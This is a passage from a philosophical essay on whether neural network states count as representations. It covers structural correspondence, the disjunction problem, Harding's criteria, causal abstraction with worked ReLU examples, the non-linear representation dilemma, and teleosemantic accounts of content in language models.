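Ramsey thinks maps and models do meet the challenge, because they share a structure with what they stand for. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car can follow an S-shaped road. The groove guides the car because its shape matches the road's, and no intelligent reader is involved.

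Morgan argues that requiring a representation to share structure with what it represents does not exclude detectors. He uses the strongest version of the requirement, which comes from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. Relations among the states of the representation must mirror relations among the states of the thing it represents, that thing's causal influence must maintain the match, and the system must use the match to guide its behaviour. A fly's temperature neurons meet all three conditions. Their activity rises and falls with the temperature because the temperature affects them, and the fly uses them to avoid heat. Even a detector with only two states has a very simple structure.

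Plants qualify too. Like animals, they have internal clocks with a cycle of roughly 24 hours. Daylight keeps the clock synchronized with the outside world, and the plant uses the clock to time processes that must happen at a particular time of day. The clock therefore represents the cycle of day and night under Gallistel's conditions. Gallistel's examples of shared structure include such clocks, and Ramsey agreed in correspondence with Morgan that plant clocks might count.

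The requirement excludes some clocks. The Somalian cavefish, which has evolved in darkness for millions of years, has an internal clock with a period of 47 hours. The clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism but does not respond to any outside cycle, so it represents nothing on this account. D also fails, because an untrained network has no successful behaviour for D to guide. Plants pass, and whether that is a problem depends on what one wanted from the theory. It does not trouble Ramsey, who asked whether a system uses something as a stand-in, not whether the system has a mind. The plant example is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped that shared structure would pick out mental representations.

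Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024), thinks Morgan is right about one reading of "using a structure" but that a stricter reading excludes many detectors. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off. If an experimenter changed the ratio to 100 and the cell still switched on for the same sounds, the cricket would escape just as often. So the cricket uses each state of the cell but not the relation between the two states.

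On the stricter reading, a system must also use the relations, so that it does worse when they no longer match the world. But simple forms of learning also meet this condition. A bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar relies on a connection between two of its states, and the connection is useful because the colour and the food occur together. Artiga adds that philosophers who find shared structure in neural networks still have to show that the networks use it in this way.

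Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend an account with two further conditions. The structure must be usable "offline", when the thing it represents is absent, and the system must be able to detect a mismatch. A rat's internal map of its surroundings seems to qualify, since the rat can use it to plan a route before setting off. Lee and Calder offer these conditions as sufficient and allow that there may be other ways to represent. If the conditions were necessary, they would exclude D and also A, because an ordinary image classifier cannot detect its own mistakes after training. Artiga suspects that in cases like the rat's map, offline use explains why the state so clearly seems to be a representation, and that shared structure contributes little, since simple detectors have it too.

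Someone might say that representation is a matter of degree instead of looking for a sharp boundary. Heart rate and plants would then represent, but much less than a rat's map does. This answers premise 5, because we can still use a notion that applies to everything to distinguish cases if it applies more strongly to some than to others.

If representation comes in degrees, it might vary with a detector's complexity. Morgan accepts that some detectors are more complex than others, but denies that this makes them more representational. A car's oil light distinguishes fewer conditions than its fuel gauge, but it is just as much a measuring instrument.

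Degree of representation could also be measured by the amount of information a state carries. This gives a sensible ranking for cats, with A at 0.53 and D at 0.10. However, D responds to every dim photograph and to no others, so it scores 1 for dimness. On this scale, D represents dimness to a higher degree than A represents cats, even though A belongs to a trained network and D does not. This version excludes only relations that score zero. A scale that measured how much a system relied on a state would treat D differently, but it would add the system's use of the state to the weak view.

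### A state that can never be wrong

The weak view also faces the disjunction problem, which philosophers associate with Jerry Fodor and which arose earlier with A's errors on blurred photographs. Suppose dogs normally trigger a certain state in an animal, and one evening a horse seen in bad light triggers it. We would naturally say that the animal has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if the state's content is whatever it covaries with, the state means "dog or horse in bad light" and can never be wrong. This bears on Ramsey's challenge, because he thinks a representation must be able to misrepresent.

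Egan describes two attempts to solve the disjunction problem, using the example of a "cat" state that a large rat triggers on a dark night. Dretske proposed in 1981 that the state gets its content during a learning period in which only cats trigger it, so it is an error when a rat triggers it later. This is hard to apply to an image classifier, since other things may trigger its cat units throughout training. Fodor proposed in 1990 that rats' power to trigger the state depends on cats' power to trigger it. If cats did not trigger the state, rats would not either, but cats would still trigger it if rats did not.

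Both proposals add something to covariation, so someone who thinks a stable relation is enough can't use either. Egan points out a further problem for accounts of this kind. A chain of causes connects the cat to the state, including a catlike pattern on the retina, and the state covaries with every link. In a classifier, the corresponding link is a pattern of pixels. These accounts need to explain why the state is about the cat rather than the pattern.

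The only reply available within the weak view is to require that a representation be invariant to other features. Horses in bad light affect the animal's state even when no dog is present, so by this standard the state does not represent dogs. This reply weakens premise 2, because far fewer relations are invariant than merely stable.

It also gives a reasonable result for D and cats. Among photographs with the same setting, D is no more likely to be active when there is a cat, so its conditional sensitivity to cats is 0. The invariance score is less reliable here because it again depends on which features someone measures. D scores about 0.80 for invariance to the setting but 0 for invariance to brightness.

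The reply is limited because D still represents dimness perfectly, whatever else is in the photograph. More generally, every unit whose activation varies perfectly tracks some function of the input, namely the function it computes. So an untrained network is still full of representations, although few are of things people care about.

Invariance doesn't explain error either. If the invariance must be strict, a state that a horse triggers does not represent dogs, so responding to the horse is not a mistake about dogs. As before, it is a correct response to "dog or horse in bad light". To say that the animal made a mistake, we would need a reason to assign the state the content "dog" even though another content fits its behaviour better.

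### Whether the word explains anything

Ramsey argues for a version of premise 5 without relying on intuitions about leaves. He asks what a theory of some mental ability would look like without representations. Presumably it would describe internal states that respond to particular inputs and help produce behaviour. But by a popular standard those states would represent the inputs, so the theory would be representational after all. If a theory without representations is almost inconceivable, finding that the mind has them is not much of a discovery. Ramsey complains that the word "representation" increasingly means little more than an "inner" or "causally relevant" state.

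Ramsey compares this with the history of astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, solid spheres explained how the stars kept their relative positions as they circled the Earth. In Copernicus's system, the Earth turned instead, so nothing had to carry the stars round, but astronomers went on believing in the spheres for some time. Ramsey thinks that representations were similarly useful in older theories, which modelled the mind on a computer manipulating symbols, but that most theories based on neural networks still use the word unnecessarily. According to Sprevak's review of the book, Ramsey claims that researchers could redescribe the states they call representations as causal relays or dispositions and carry on much as before.

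Krakauer and Ramsey have recently made this argument against Pohl and colleagues, whose measures of sensitivity, specificity and invariance proponents of the weak view can use. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise it in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey's position is that describing neural states as "causal mediators" has the same explanatory and predictive benefits as describing them as representations. For example, if we say that A lies on a causal path from cats in photographs to the score for "cat", we expect that A will be active for most new cat photographs and that silencing A will tend to lower the score. It is not obvious what else we should expect if we add that A *represents* cats.

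If this is right, it is a problem for more than the weak view. Pohl and colleagues also consider whether the rest of the system uses the information in a state, but a state that the system uses may still be only a mediator. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations consume the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* makes the same case against Pohl and colleagues, but it is sceptical only about neurons and accepts that there are cognitive representations at higher levels of description. Applied to networks, this would mean that single units like A may be the wrong place to look for representations, even if the network as a whole represents cats.

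Liberals accept that representations are very common but deny that this makes them trivial. Artiga describes the dispute as one about scope. Liberals count the firing of light-sensitive cells in the eye as a representation, alongside beliefs and perceptions, while their opponents look for criteria that exclude mere detectors. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend liberal usage on practical grounds. They argue that scientists do not yet know which properties of the brain will help to explain cognition, so it would be a mistake to rule out detectors in advance because some philosophers think they are not representations.

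A liberal can also point out that a universal property can still be informative. Every object has a temperature, but it is still worth knowing that a patient's is 39 degrees. Similarly, even if it is trivial that A represents something, we learn more from the claims that A represents cats with a sensitivity of 0.53 and is invariant to the setting. Those claims could have been false of A, and they are false of D.

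I think this is a good answer to the charge that the weak view makes every claim about representation empty. It answers Krakauer and Ramsey less well, because "varies with cats" would report the same measurements as "represents cats". A defender of the weak view can either accept that the two phrases mean the same thing or identify something that "represents" adds.

Many liberals add a further condition to the weak view. Artiga appeals to biological function, as in the stickleback discussion above. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, takes a representation of something to be a state with the function of tracking it, but uses Robert Cummins's notion of function, on which a part's function is roughly what it contributes to some ability of the whole system. Both accounts allow for simple detectors, and both can exclude D because nothing has selected it and it contributes to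 no ability worth explaining. But they exclude it through conditions on where a state came from or what it does, and the weak view includes no such conditions.

A liberal who keeps to the weak view has to accept that D represents dimness. On that view, a network has representations from the start, and training changes what they represent rather than creating them. A unit that once tracked dim light may come to track cats.

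## The stricter view, on which the system must use the state

On a stricter view, a state represents a feature only if the system uses the information the state carries, so unit D does not represent dimness.

Harding has worked out a version of this view for neural networks. It starts from a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is, such as the score that training tries to improve. The activation patterns at a layer represent a feature if they meet three criteria:

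- Information: the patterns carry information about the feature.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for a pattern to misrepresent the feature of some input.

Harding takes these criteria from existing theories in the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them more as building blocks for a theory of representation than as a strict definition.

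The information criterion is roughly the weak view, and a probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to meet it. Under the use criterion, the network's outputs should get worse if someone reduces the information about the feature, in whatever form the later layers read it, and leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged. D fails this test because an untrained classifier has no performance to degrade. So does the language model that assigns the same pronouns after an engineer deletes "male" from the activations at "doctor".

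The third criterion exists because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This can be true only if some state of the model can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. On Harding's account, a state is incorrect if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property the input lacks, which usually makes the output worse.

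The task therefore provides a standard of correctness, which the weak view lacked. Suppose a blurred photograph of a dog activates unit A, the cat detector, and the classifier answers "cat". Because this answer is incorrect for the task, there is reason to say that A misrepresented the dog as a cat, rather than correctly representing "a cat or a blurred dog".

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. For example, a model might correctly represent "waltzes" as a noun and still reject the sentence because it handles nouns badly. The paper also argues that a general account should not make representation relative to a task, though it allows this for Harding's practical purposes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) has its own versions of the first two criteria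 and calls the third redundant for its purposes. All three works agree that the system must use the state.

### Why correlation cannot establish use

Pohl and colleagues call a neural response functional if later processes that need information about a feature get it from that response. This is a causal claim, so their measures of sensitivity, specificity and invariance cannot establish it. In their example of someone deciding whether to eat an apple, activity from the brain area that represents ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area. Activity there then carries information about both the apple's ripeness and the person's decision, but it plays no part in the decision.

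The same thing can happen in a classifier. Suppose unit E has the same incoming weights as A, but all its outgoing weights are zero. E and A are active for exactly the same photographs, so they get the same score on every measure, and E predicts the answer "cat" just as well as A does. But no later unit receives anything from E.

Holding the feature fixed helps a little. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment by Bradley and others that used moving images of a transparent rotating cylinder. The direction of rotation is ambiguous, so the perceived direction sometimes flips while the display stays the same. Activity in MT, an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion, predicted which direction the observer would report. Differences in the display therefore can't have caused both the activity and the report. But this kind of test would not distinguish A from E, because E copies A's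 errors and so predicts the classifier's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

An intervention does distinguish them. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated MT neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion, the monkeys' reports of the direction they saw shifted towards it. In a network, one can set A to zero and check whether the score for "cat" falls, then set E to zero, which changes nothing.

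Silencing a unit is a crude test, however. If a unit is always 1 and keeps a later sum above zero, setting it to 0 might ruin the classifier's answers even though the unit carries no information. To show that a network uses a state *as* information about a feature, one has to show that each value of the state has the effect it should have if it stood for the corresponding value of the feature.

### A circuit and a network that implements it

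Geiger, Harding and Icard make this idea precise with causal abstraction, their test for whether a system implements a computation. They treat the network and a simpler algorithm as systems of variables, in which some variables determine others, and compare the effects of corresponding interventions in the two systems.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs match. They match if both contain two objects of the same kind or both contain two different ones. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces, but not a circle and a square. A circle and a square match a smiling face and a frowning one.

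A simple circuit can do this with four inputs, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. It has two intermediate variables. The first, *s*₁, is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. The second, *s*₂, compares *x*₃ and *x*₄ in the same way. The output is 1, for "match", if *s*₁ and *s*₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small ReLU network that does the task. Its first layer has four units:

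ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

At most one of the first two units is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂. Call this *p*, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair *q*. With inputs of 0 and 1, *p* is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different. The second layer computes

ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p*, *q*.

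The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds the results and applies a last ReLU:

*y* = ReLU(|*p* − *q*| − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*).

An output of 0 means "match", and anything above 0 means "no match". There are sixteen possible inputs, but only four combinations of *p* and *q*, so one input of each kind is enough to check the network:

| Input | First layer | Second layer | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
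|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | 0 | match |

Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two output weights as 0.99, without minus signs. With positive weights, the sum in the bottom row would be 1.98 and the network would wrongly answer "no match". Their example simplifies a longer one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that subtracts these terms, so the missing minus signs are a misprint.

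With inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work without these two terms, since |*p* − *q*| is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. The terms matter when inputs can take other values. For example, the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 0) match because each contains two different numbers, but *p* is 2 and *q* is 1, so |*p* − *q*| is 1, which would give "no match". Subtracting 0.99 × 3 brings the sum below zero and corrects the answer.

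To compare the network with the circuit, one needs a mapping between them. The first two units of the first layer correspond to *s*₁, which is 1 when both units are at zero. The next two correspond to *s*₂ in the same way. The output corresponds to the circuit's output, and the second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. Let *L* be the network, *H* the circuit and *i* an intervention on the network. If τ translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and ω translates interventions in the same way, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network when

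τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the circuit.

In the usual intervention, called an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the base, and replace some of its activations with those that another input, the source, produces. When the base is 1, 1, 1, 1, all four units in the first layer are at zero, and the network answers "match". Suppose researchers then replace the third and fourth units' activations with 1 and 0, the values they have when the second pair is 1, 0. This makes *q* equal to 1 while *p* is still 0, so the output is 0.01 and the answer changes to "no match". In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets *s*₂ to 0 while *s*₁ stays at 1, and the answer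 also changes to "no match".

The swap also created a misrepresentation. The second pair is still 1, 1, but the two units are in the state that normally occurs when the pair's values differ, so the network gives the wrong answer. Before the swap, the units carried information about whether the second pair's values matched, and the network used it. The example therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria.

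With a different base, the same false state has the opposite effect. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the correct answer is "no match". If we swap in 1 and 0 as before, *p* and *q* are both 1, and the network answers "match". This is what we would expect if the two units stood for "the second pair is different" and the rest of the network compared the pairs. Earlier, Krakauer and Ramsey asked what the word "representation" adds to the claim that a state is a causal mediator. Here it adds predictions about what each value of the state will do in combination with other states. They could reply that this describes a well-organised set of mediators, but the predictions are much more specific than the claim that silencing the units would change the output.

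The match is limited to swapped values that some input produces. No input sets the third and fourth units both to 1. If someone forced them to 1 with 1, 1, 1, 1 as the base, *q* would be 2 and the output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no match". But the two units would be equal, so a mapping that checked only for equality would translate their state as "same". The claim that the network implements the circuit therefore covers only states that occur when the network runs normally, and combinations of those states.

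A misrepresentation that nobody created on purpose is also harder to identify. Suppose a trained network matches the circuit almost perfectly but treats one particular unequal pair as equal, and so gives a wrong answer. Another circuit, in which *s*₂ means "the same, or this particular pair", matches the network perfectly, and on that description there is no misrepresentation, although it seems natural to say that there is one. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognize that the possibility of error depends on preferring the less accurate circuit, and they suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. A larger system might treat the network's answer as an error and correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally give better predictions.

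### Why trained networks need a rotation

Geiger, Harding and Icard built their network by hand so that pairs of units would line up with variables in the circuit. Training rarely produces anything so neat. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that has two inputs and should answer "yes" only if both are 1. Its two units compute, to two decimal places,

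0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1.8. For the input 1, 1 they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88. No other input gives more than 1.28, so the network is always right.

An obvious algorithm for this task stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks that both are 1. To test whether the network's first unit corresponds to the first variable, we can run the network on 0, 1 and replace that unit's activation with its activation on 1, 1. The same swap in the algorithm puts a 1 in both variables, so the algorithm outputs "yes", but the network adds 0.60 to 0.94, gets 1.54 and outputs "no".

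The mismatch disappears if we describe the activations along different directions. The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, and rotating the activation space back gives coordinates equal to *x*₁ and *x*₂. Swapping the first coordinate turns the state for 0, 1 into the state for 1, 1, and the network answers "yes". As with the cat and the car, each unit mixes two things that lie along separate directions.

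For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues find the rotation by training. They keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the rotation so that swaps along the new directions have the effects the algorithm predicts. Their score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

The researchers tested the method on a three-layer network trained to do the same-or-different task perfectly. With the best rotation of the first layer, the circuit with two "same" variables scored 1.00. An exhaustive search over groups of whole units found no match above 0.60, and the unit-based match closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. An algorithm that stored the first object and did everything else in one step never scored much above 0.5, which is chance. So one correct algorithm scored higher than another, although these scores come from the same data used to fit the rotations.

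Even a perfect score does not establish what part of a network represents. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "a man is talking in a car" follows from "a man is talking in a taxi". After a rotation, part of the model's activation space behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word ("taxi") entails the second ("car"). But a second rotation split that part almost perfectly into one piece for each word, so it was storing the two words rather than the entailment between them. When they tried to split the variable for "the first pair is the same" in the same way, they could not recover the identity of the first object, and the score stayed at about 0.5.

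### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a simple way to redescribe a network's states, but the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complex the redescription can be. This revives Putnam and Searle's argument that almost any system implements almost any computation if any mapping between their states is allowed.

For example, suppose a program passes through states P, Q, P and R during one run. A wall warming in the sun has four different temperatures at four successive moments. We can map the first and third temperatures to P, the second to Q and the fourth to R. Under this mapping the wall goes through the same sequence as the program, and so it "implements" that run, but only because we chose the mapping to make the sequences match.

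Geiger, Harding and Icard explain that such arguments treat each state of the system as a single whole and place very few constraints on the mapping. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must have a separate part for each part of the computation, with causal relations that match those in the computation. No part of the wall stands for any one of the program's variables, and nobody has shown what the wall would do if one of those variables had a different value. Many philosophers expected conditions like Chalmers's to block the argument. Causal abstraction imposes such conditions, since it depends on what happens under interventions on each variable.

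But even these conditions allow strange mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same-or-different task. One of its variables, *t*₁, is 1 if the items in the first pair are the same. The other, *t*₂, takes all four inputs and is 1 if the two pairs match. The circuit outputs a copy of *t*₂. It never uses *t*₁, and no variable represents whether the items in the second pair are the same.

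We can define *s*₁ as *t*₁, and *s*₂ as 1 when *t*₁ and *t*₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the first pair is different and the pairs match, *t*₁ is 0 and *t*₂ is 1, so *s*₂ is 0, correctly indicating that the second pair is different. The new description loses no information, and under it the second circuit is the same as the first. But the interventions become peculiar, because setting *s*₁ to 0 requires both holding *t*₁ at 0 and rewiring *t*₂ to be 1 exactly when *x*₃ and *x*₄ are different.

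Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is almost always possible if the change of description can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
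- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation pattern that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables to fit.
- The network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values produced by actual inputs. The second and third assumptions suggest why. If each activation pattern identifies its input, and each answer has at least one pattern that leads to it, an unrestricted mapping can work like a lookup table. For each combination of swapped states, it can supply a pattern that leads to the answer the algorithm would give.

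The theorem shows only that such mappings exist. To find out whether training can discover them, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of mapping. The first used the units as they are, and the second used a linear change of directions, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had done. The third used a reversible neural network, which can transform the activation space nonlinearly. They tested all three on swaps held out of training.

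The first experiment used the same-or-different task and a three-layer network with 16 units in each hidden layer. With linear mappings, the match to the circuit fell sharply in the third layer, much as in the earlier study, but with the non-linear mapping it was nearly perfect at every layer. The match therefore no longer seemed to show where the network computes the two relations. Even when the network had random weights, the most complex mapping scored over 80 per cent.

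The algorithm that stores only the first object was an exception and scored about 50 per cent with all three mappings. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to find the match in this case. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the same experiments as showing that the required interventions are strikingly hard to learn, but that is true only of this algorithm, since the interventions for the others were easy enough to learn to cause the problem.

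Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to". The proposed algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched the small trained models that had not learned the task, though less well. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when its weights were random.

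These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model cannot, so the mapping must have supplied most of the success after a swap. If a perfect match were enough to show use, an untrained language model would count as using a representation of who gave what to whom, which is the kind of case the stricter view was meant to exclude.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that a network uses in some other form, but if they allow any mapping, a match is uninformative. There is no agreed principle for deciding how much complexity to accept in return for a better score.

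### Which mappings should count?

The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings. Another reason to do this, unrelated to untrained networks, is that the next layer can read any direction, such as the cat's, with a single weighted sum. For a similar reason, Harding says that the probes standing in for a network's later layers should by default be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires.

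In the input layer of the hand-built network, a linear mapping cannot separate the cases where *x*₃ and *x*₄ are the same from the cases where they differ. Whatever the weights, the weighted sums for 0, 0 and 1, 1 add up to the same total as those for 0, 1 and 1, 0, so no cut-off can separate the two groups. After one layer, the sum of the third and fourth units is 0 if the pair is the same and 1 if it is different. A linear mapping can therefore recover "same" only after the network has computed it, whereas an unrestricted mapping could compute it from the raw input.

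This is a good reason to prefer simple mappings, but it doesn't show that only linear ones should count. The next layer's ReLU is non-linear, and several later layers together can extract information that no single weighted sum could. *Causal Abstraction* warns that a framework with linearity built in may be too restrictive. Csordás and colleagues found such a case when they trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model realised non-linearly. That supports the linear representation hypothesis as a working assumption about such models, but it doesn't make linearity part of what it means to use information.

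Linear mappings don't always avoid the problem either. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried their method on untrained networks and had no success with small ones. But the scores rose when they made the hidden layer vastly larger than the 16-number input, because a large random network contains more accidental structure that a rotation can pick out.

Another argument for linear mappings is that they give more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear mapping's score rose over training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the complex mapping's score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned some of the task too. If the only reason to trust linear mappings is that they give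 untrained networks low scores, the argument for restricting mappings to linear ones is circular.

One could instead require a mapping to pick out "natural" parts of the system, or parts that already have the right content on some independent theory. Either requirement would exclude the strange cases, but a standard of naturalness needs its own defence, and relying on an independent theory of content would mean giving up the idea that a state gets its content from its place in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that neither restriction follows from their starting view of causal explanation, on which an explanation should show how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. Even a very strange mapping does this if it matches every intervention.

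They therefore accept that a network implements every algorithm for which such a mapping exists, but deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should also let us predict cases we have not examined. Suppose a child does the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying the child follows the first circuit. We should then expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, the state we identified represents at most the sameness of faces.

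Researchers have a clear reason for this requirement, whatever they think about untrained networks. They see only a small sample of what a model does, and they want to know how it will behave on other inputs and after more training. They would ask as much of an explanation of anything else. Some evidence also suggests that good mappings can meet this requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables in language models with linear mappings alone and found that this helped to predict the models' behaviour on variants of a task. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and the variants changed the currency.

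The complex mappings do worse on this test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping for the Pythia models on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model keeps track of who is giving.

However, Sutter and colleagues always tested on swaps that they had not used in training, so the mappings that scored so well on untrained models had also generalised to new examples. Those examples differed less from the training data than sentences with new names did. A requirement that a mapping work in new cases must therefore specify which cases, and that depends on what the explanation is for. A mapping that works only for these few names may be enough to explain how a model handles them, but not how it handles names in general.

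## Training history, structure and explanatory purpose as sources of content

A mapping that works in new cases does not settle what a state is about. Suppose researchers swap the activation of unit A, the cat detector, between photographs, and the classifier's answers change exactly as they should if A stood for "contains a cat". Because nearly every cat in the collection has visible fur, and every one is a cat in a photograph, the result fits "contains cat fur" and "is what people call a cat picture" about as well. Harding chooses a task to set the standard of correctness, but this leaves open what the task really is. Philosophers have looked for an answer in the state's history, the structure it belongs to, and the purposes of whoever is studying it.

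### What a state was selected to do

According to teleosemantics, a family of theories that Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, a state's content comes from its function, which comes from its history. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping. Those hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise does not explain why animals still have hearts.

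Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this reasoning to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. If evolution kept the cells because they responded to edges, then detecting edges is their function. In Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn, the cells fire without an edge, so they fail at their function and misrepresent. The same reasoning deals with the disjunction problem. A horse in bad light may trigger an animal's dog state, but responding to horses is not why the state survived, so its content does not include horses.

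In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the philosopher Iwan Williams takes another example from Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Frogs snap at little black flying things. This behaviour has persisted because those things have usually been flies, or at least nutritious. Their size and colour did not in themselves benefit the frogs. The frog's task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that swallows a black pellet has failed at it.

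Fur plays roughly the same role for unit A as blackness does for the frog. If A detects cats by their fur, training preserved the unit because photographs showing fur were mostly labelled "cat", and they were labelled "cat" because they showed cats. The training history therefore favours "cat" over "fur" as the unit's content.

Training history helps less in choosing between "cat" and "cat picture" as the content of A. The labellers saw only pictures, and training compared the network's answers with their labels, so a picture of a toy cat that fooled them would have strengthened A as much as a picture of a real one. One could say that A's function is to detect cats, since the labels were mostly right, or to detect whatever labellers call a cat, since training checked answers only against the labels. The frog case leaves a similar choice between flies and food in general. Coelho Mollo and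 Millière think that philosophers worry too much about such choices, because a theory of content is a scientific tool and need not assign every state one exact content.

The standard objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate talks and acts like anyone else, but it has no history, so on the classical theory none of its states represents anything.

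Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two language models with identical weights. One acquired them through ordinary training, while the other was randomly initialized with the same weights by pure chance. The two models respond to every prompt in the same way, and any intervention has the same effect on both. They accept that only the trained model represents anything, because the duplicate's states have no causal connection to the world and were not selected for the information they carry.

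This is easier to accept if the aim is to explain success, because training explains why the first model's states match the facts, while the duplicate's states match them only by luck. But the duplicate's history makes no difference to someone who wants to predict what it will do next, or to change it, because they need the same description that works for the original.

Shea's version of the theory softens this consequence. Williams explains that Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a behaviour and so give it a function: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the survival of the individual system. According to Landau and Keren, Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks it can acquire some as it learns and its successful habits stabilise. A network with frozen weights cannot learn, but its behaviour might still gain a function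 through the third process if its owners keep running it because its answers are good.

*Representation in large language models* challenges the link to success with the example of someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass rose pointing the wrong way and therefore reliably gets lost. The map still represents the city, so a representation can enable steady failure as well as steady success. The paper requires only that a representation enable *robust* behaviour, which survives small changes in conditions. Shea could reply that success matters when a representation's content is being established, not every time someone uses it, so the map-maker's successes would be enough.

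### Whether predicting text selects for facts

Language models learn about the world through what people write, much as a classifier learns about cats through the people who label its data. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared a symbol-processing computer to someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Bender and Koller updated the thought experiment in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so intuitively its messages about coconuts mean only what the castaway receiving them reads into them.

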